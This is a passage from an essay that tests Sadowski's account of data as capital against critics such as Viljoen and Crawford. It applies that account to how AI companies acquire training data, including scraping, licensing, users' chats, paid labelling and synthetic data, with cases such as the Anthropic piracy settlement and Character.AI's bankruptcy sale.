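Sadowski's remedies follow from treating data as capital. Governments sometimes use capital controls to limit how much money people can move across a border. Sadowski suggests similar rules for data, covering what kinds companies may collect and how, where they may send and store it, and how much they may hold in total and about any one person. He also mentions running crucial parts of the data economy as public infrastructure, an idea he takes from *The Economist*.

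Limits on collection could protect people who never read the terms, much as food safety rules protect people who never read labels. A limit on the total amount of data is harder to justify, since one medical file may do more harm than a million turbine readings. Companies may also say they can't comply. In *The Hypocrisy of Data Governance*, Shafiq, Figueira and colleagues argue that technology companies boast to advertisers and customers about how well they manage data, then call the task difficult or impossible when someone tries to hold them accountable. A regulator could start by asking what these companies have promised their advertisers.

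Public ownership could remove private rent, but the state also watches people. Sadowski quotes a US intelligence chief who told senators in 2016 that agencies might use connected household devices for surveillance. A publicly owned data store would therefore need strict limits on which parts of government could use it.

### When one person's data affects another

Viljoen doubts that individual consent or payment could settle the question, even if both worked perfectly. She distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company collecting their data from the "horizontal" relations between that person and others like them. Companies want data largely because horizontal relations let them use what they learn from some people to predict or influence others.

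Viljoen imagines a former gang member, Adam, who shares pictures of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website and uses the pictures to build a recognition tool for the police. The police then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share the pictures and approves of the result. Viljoen points out that paying Adam would not help Ben, and neither would giving Adam a stronger right to refuse, since he doesn't want to refuse.

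Another of her examples is a problem for Sadowski's definition. An advertiser or employer could learn that a woman is pregnant from her fertility app, or could infer it with 95% confidence from features she shares with women known to be pregnant. Her interest in keeping the pregnancy private is the same in both cases. But in the second case, the company might have paid all the other women and obtained their full consent, so it could pass both of Sadowski's tests and still invade her privacy.

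In *Data as Property?*, an earlier essay in Phenomenal World (2020), Viljoen also argues that paying people for their data could make things worse. People who most need the money would feel the most pressure to sell, and a lawful market might make harmful uses of the data look legitimate. Stronger rights to refuse, however, could let individuals withhold data that a public health service needs.

Viljoen is only partly Sadowski's opponent. The essay cites his article, and the notes to her interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, *Why We Need a Democratic Approach to Data*, list him among the critics whose side she prefers. Her argument undermines his tests more than his remedies, which are mostly collective already. She wants democratic institutions to decide what data organisations collect and for what purposes. Her examples include Barcelona's civic data trust, which gives residents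 more say over the city's data, and census agencies, which work under strict rules on confidentiality and use.

However, a democratic body could vote to build the gang database, and people with Ben's tattoo would be a small minority of the voters. Viljoen's standard for democratic control includes equality, so a majority vote alone wouldn't justify using data to oppress a group. She would also keep some individual rights, including rights over unique biometric identifiers and against being singled out by processing meant to study whole populations. But Ben's tattoo isn't unique, which is why the police stopped him. To protect him, a court or some other body would have to be able to overrule the majority on his behalf. Ben would then have something very like an individual right, though it would cover how others use data rather than data about himself.

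## How well does the argument explain AI companies' demand for data?

AI takes up only a few lines of the 2019 article. Sadowski quotes Andrew Ng on launching products to get data, and says that AI and self-driving vehicles need "mountains of diverse data". He also says that facial recognition misidentifies people of colour because developers trained it mostly on white men's faces. The facial recognition example is slightly at odds with the charge of extraction, since the obvious way to fix the software is to collect more faces. The article does not cover chatbots or the text they learn from, so it is mostly other writers who have applied its argument to today's AI companies.

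### How the argument reached AI

Crawford (2021) quotes Sadowski at length on the endless accumulation of data in *The Atlas of AI*, a book about the labour, minerals and data behind AI systems, and calls mass extraction the layer that makes AI function. Crawford adds another reason the accumulation is endless, which is that machine learning models need more data to become more accurate but never reach full precision, so there is always a case for collecting more.

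Crawford's point is a better reason than the one the article gives, because it explains why a company might want more of the same kind of data. Suppose a system's error rate halves whenever its training data quadruples. With 1 million records it makes mistakes 8% of the time, with 4 million 4%, with 16 million 2% and with 64 million 1%. More data always helps, but the first halving took 3 million extra records and the last took 48 million. At some point further improvement costs more than it is worth, and a company that wants profit stops there. Crawford's point therefore explains why a company would want a very large amount of data, but not why it would want an unlimited amount.

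Pieper (2025), an environmental sociologist, also uses the concept of extraction but changes it. In *Is data material?*, extraction means reducing people and things to a few useful properties and ignoring everything else about them. A company could do that to someone who had agreed to it and been paid well, so Pieper's extraction can pass both of Sadowski's tests. Pieper also thinks that criticism of AI concentrates too much on data and too little on energy, minerals and labour, partly because critics came to AI from studying "big data". In *Big Data & Society*, the journal that published Sadowski's article, no title contained "artificial intelligence" between 2010 and 2016, but 22 did between 2017 and 2023.

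Törnberg (2025) argues in *Hype, financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism* that investors take critical accounts of the power data gives its owners as good news, and includes Sadowski's description of data as "a new frontier of accumulation" among those accounts. If enough investors believe that data gives a company unusual power, they bid up its shares, and the company can spend the money on becoming powerful. Critics who exaggerate what data can do may therefore help raise the share price.

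### What Sadowski has said since

Sadowski's *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025) has a chapter on data. Forelle (2026), reviewing the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, says the chapter still describes data as an end in itself, and adds that the people who build models enjoy prestige while those who clean and prepare the data go largely unrecognised. Crane, reviewing the book for the socialist website Counterfire, points out that companies call data precious but treat it as junk by feeding it into AI models with very little checking.

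When a company doesn't care what its data contains, it is behaving roughly as one would expect if data worked like money, since people don't mind which £10 note they get. But when a company filters its data or pays extra for a particular kind, it is treating data as a raw material again.

Developers also train models on text generated by other models. Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* (2026) traces that phrase to a tweet by Sadowski in February 2023. He likened a system trained heavily on other systems' output to an "inbred mutant", alluding to the royal family known for marrying its cousins. Models can deteriorate if developers train each one indiscriminately on the output of the last. But the comparison has been a poor forecast for the industry so far, because models have become far more capable since 2023 even as developers have used more generated data.

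Sadowski now emphasises labour more in explaining why companies invest in AI. In *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), he described AI as an attempt to build a "perpetual value machine" that would create unlimited surplus value without workers. He also said that suppliers were driving AI and that there was nowhere near enough consumer demand to justify the investment. Demand has grown enormously since that interview in January 2025.

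In Marx's theory the perpetual value machine can't work. The pottery workshop's surplus came from its potters, so a workshop without potters would make no surplus. But the first workshop to replace its potters could still sell at £60 while its rivals were paying wages, and keep the difference until they caught up. Each owner therefore has a reason to try, even if they would all lose their surplus once every workshop had done it. Readers who reject the labour theory of value needn't accept that the surplus would disappear, and can simply say that companies want to save on wages.

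AI companies use data to automate work. This purpose is hard to reconcile with the claim in "When Data Is Capital" that companies want data as an end in itself, and it explains more of what they do than that claim does.

### Where training data comes from

AI companies get data in several ways, and Sadowski's argument fits some of them much better than others.

| Source | Gathered ahead of any use? | Consent | Payment |
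|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped text | Often | Seldom sought | Usually none |
| Licensed text | Seldom | From the owner, who may not be the writer | Yes, to the owner |
| Users' conversations | Partly | A setting or the terms of service | Use of the service, which some users also pay for |
| Commissioned data | No | Yes, as part of a job | Wages or fees |
| Generated data | Seldom | Not from the people behind the original data | None to those people |

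Scraped text fits the argument best. People who wrote on public web pages never clicked "agree" to an AI company's terms, so even Sadowski's word "acquiescence" would overstate their consent. Crawford found the same with pictures, which researchers took from sites such as Flickr and YouTube, often without people's knowledge.

The best evidence of hoarding comes from a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, which makes Claude. In a June 2025 order, Judge William Alsup described how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books for a general library. Employees intended to keep books forever, including ones the company had decided never to use for training. This closely matches what Sadowski describes. But keeping a book costs almost nothing once a company has the file, so even a slight chance of finding a use for it would be reason enough to keep it.

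Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, so it didn't require the authors' permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not fair use. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for the piracy, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought and scanned one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing more, but it would still lack their consent, which Sadowski's test requires.

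Crawford identifies a different loss, in which text that people made in common becomes a source of private income. The text may remain public, but a company owns the model built from it. In *AI is capital*, Dean likewise describes training data as the product of billions of people's everyday interactions. Paying each writer wouldn't fully answer this complaint, because it concerns who controls the resulting model.

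Licensed text comes closest to being a commodity. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reddit told investors the same year that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. The buyers knew what they wanted the text for, and the sellers agreed to license it. But Reddit's users wrote the site's discussions and received no share of the fees, so most of that income looks like rent. HarperCollins treated its authors better in 2024, asking some of them for permission and offering $2,500 a book.

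Chatbots resemble the products Ng describes, which are launched to collect data, except that chatbots also bring in revenue. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer service whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refused. Users could refuse and keep the service, which is better than the take-it-or-leave-it terms Sadowski criticises, but the switch was set to yes by default. The request went to paying subscribers as well as free users, so some people were both paying the company and supplying it with data. It didn't go to business customers, whose contracts already kept their data out of training. This supports Sadowski's complaint about bargaining power, because customers who could negotiate had better terms than those who could only accept or refuse what was offered.

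### Data made to order

Companies also pay people to write examples, label pictures and judge a model's answers. A company that hires a chemist to write worked solutions knows what the data is for, and the chemist agrees to the job and gets paid. Commissioned data is therefore harder to call extraction than data from any other human source.

Marx's theory of exploitation also applies most easily to paid data labelling. The arguments over whether browsing counts as labour don't arise, because the company or its contractor buys people's working time. A labeller on very low pay can be exploited in Marx's sense, whereas Sadowski's objection depends entirely on whether the pay is fair. esimperl reports in *No data, no AI* that Fairwork, a project that rates companies' treatment of workers in 39 countries, has begun to examine the supply chains for AI data.

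Synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates, presents a more serious challenge. Steinhoff's *Toward a political economy of synthetic data* (2024), which cites Sadowski's article, argues that such data offers companies a way around public and regulatory resistance to surveillance. Steinhoff also attributes its appeal to capital's tendency to make its own circuit independent of people, since synthetic data lets machines help produce the material for training other machines.

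If Steinhoff is right, companies could go on accumulating data indefinitely while taking less and less of it from people. That accumulation would look more like Marx's circuit than anything in the 2019 article, but Sadowski's objection about consent would apply to much less of the data.

Susser and Seeman (2024), in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data*, doubt that synthetic data is so separate from real people. A hospital might, for example, use its patients' records to generate records of imaginary patients. These are useful only if they preserve patterns from the real records, and a badly built generator may reproduce details of an actual person. Even if synthetic faces match no real person, a company could use them to improve a system for identifying protesters. Susser and Seeman also point out that people make all data, including "real" data. Sadowski makes the same point when he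 argues that data is manufactured. Susser and Seeman worry that the word "synthetic" will lead regulators to ask fewer questions about where the data came from.

The claim that synthetic data can contain no more empirical information than the data it came from holds for imaginary patients, but it is weaker for mathematics. A company can have a model attempt thousands of proofs and use a proof checker to discard the wrong ones. The remaining proofs may teach the next model something that was in no earlier text, and the company can get them without observing anyone. This method works best where a machine can check the answer. A proof checker can't verify a prediction of what customers will want next year, so advertisers have less to gain from the method than developers of mathematical or coding models.

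### Character.AI and the conversion of chats into money

When a company with a large store of personal data goes bankrupt, it has to find out what somebody will pay for the data. Character.AI, which let people talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. It had years of intimate conversations, which one might expect advertisers and developers of other chatbots to value.

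Bourdieu's idea of convertibility fits Character.AI's sale of users' chats, because turning the data into money depended on a willing buyer, a court's approval and the users' ages. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Adults' data would move with the platform, but under-18s' accounts and data would not.

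The bid was around 3% of the old valuation. It covered a working service and its remaining users as well as the chats, and the buyer may have expected some parts of the business to lose money, so the bid doesn't show what the chats alone were worth. But a very large store of conversations didn't keep the company solvent. As Sadowski allows, a company can hold data without being able to make enough money from it.

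The sale also partly supports Birch and colleagues' view that users are the real asset, because the buyer took the chats together with a service that would keep producing them. Alexander (2025), in *Data and AI mystification*, notes that the law on user data is highly ambiguous. Since the data is also missing from the accounts, a company can encourage investors to value it highly without putting a figure on it, which makes it easy to tell the kind of story Törnberg describes. Character.AI's fall in value fits that account, although lawsuits over the deaths of young users had also damaged the business.

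### Chips and data

If data is the capital that matters most to AI companies, it is odd how little they seem to spend on it. Financial Times' *The new markets for AI data* (2025), an opinion article that also appears on Goldman Sachs's website, names power, computing and data as AI's three main components and calls data the least discussed. The known sums are lopsided too. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres supplied about 93% of it, or $107.7 billion. Adding together the Anthropic settlement, the News Corp agreement and Reddit's licences gives:

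($1.5 billion + $0.25 billion + $0.2 billion) ÷ $107.7 billion ≈ 1.8%

These three payments, some spread over years, come to less than 2% of what Nvidia earned from data centres in three months. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's customers use many of the chips to run models rather than train them, and the total for data leaves out undisclosed licences and all spending on commissioned work. But the omitted spending would have to be enormous to close the gap.

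If companies take data without paying, as Sadowski says, they will spend little on it however much they need it, so low spending doesn't show that data is unimportant. The figures are equally compatible with the view that computing is scarce and data is easy to get.

AI companies can also use computing to produce some kinds of data instead of collecting it. A company that generates and checks mathematical proofs buys chips to get data, so part of what it spends on data becomes revenue for Nvidia. The circuit then runs from money to computing to data to a better model and, if customers pay enough, back to more money. Data is one stage of this circuit, and the chips for computing are currently the most expensive part.

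Sadowski told Hendrix that he approved of the US Federal Trade Commission's orders making companies delete both illicitly acquired data and the algorithms built on it. If a company has already trained a model, deleting only the data leaves it with most of what it wanted from the data. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files but not any model.

Licensing prices give a slightly better idea of what data is worth, because a seller can refuse. The disclosed prices are still small compared with the cost of chips, probably because a company can train a good model without any one newspaper or discussion site, though it could hardly train one without any human writing. Each publisher is in much the same position as the last of the 10,000 people in the earlier example, whom the company could easily do without.
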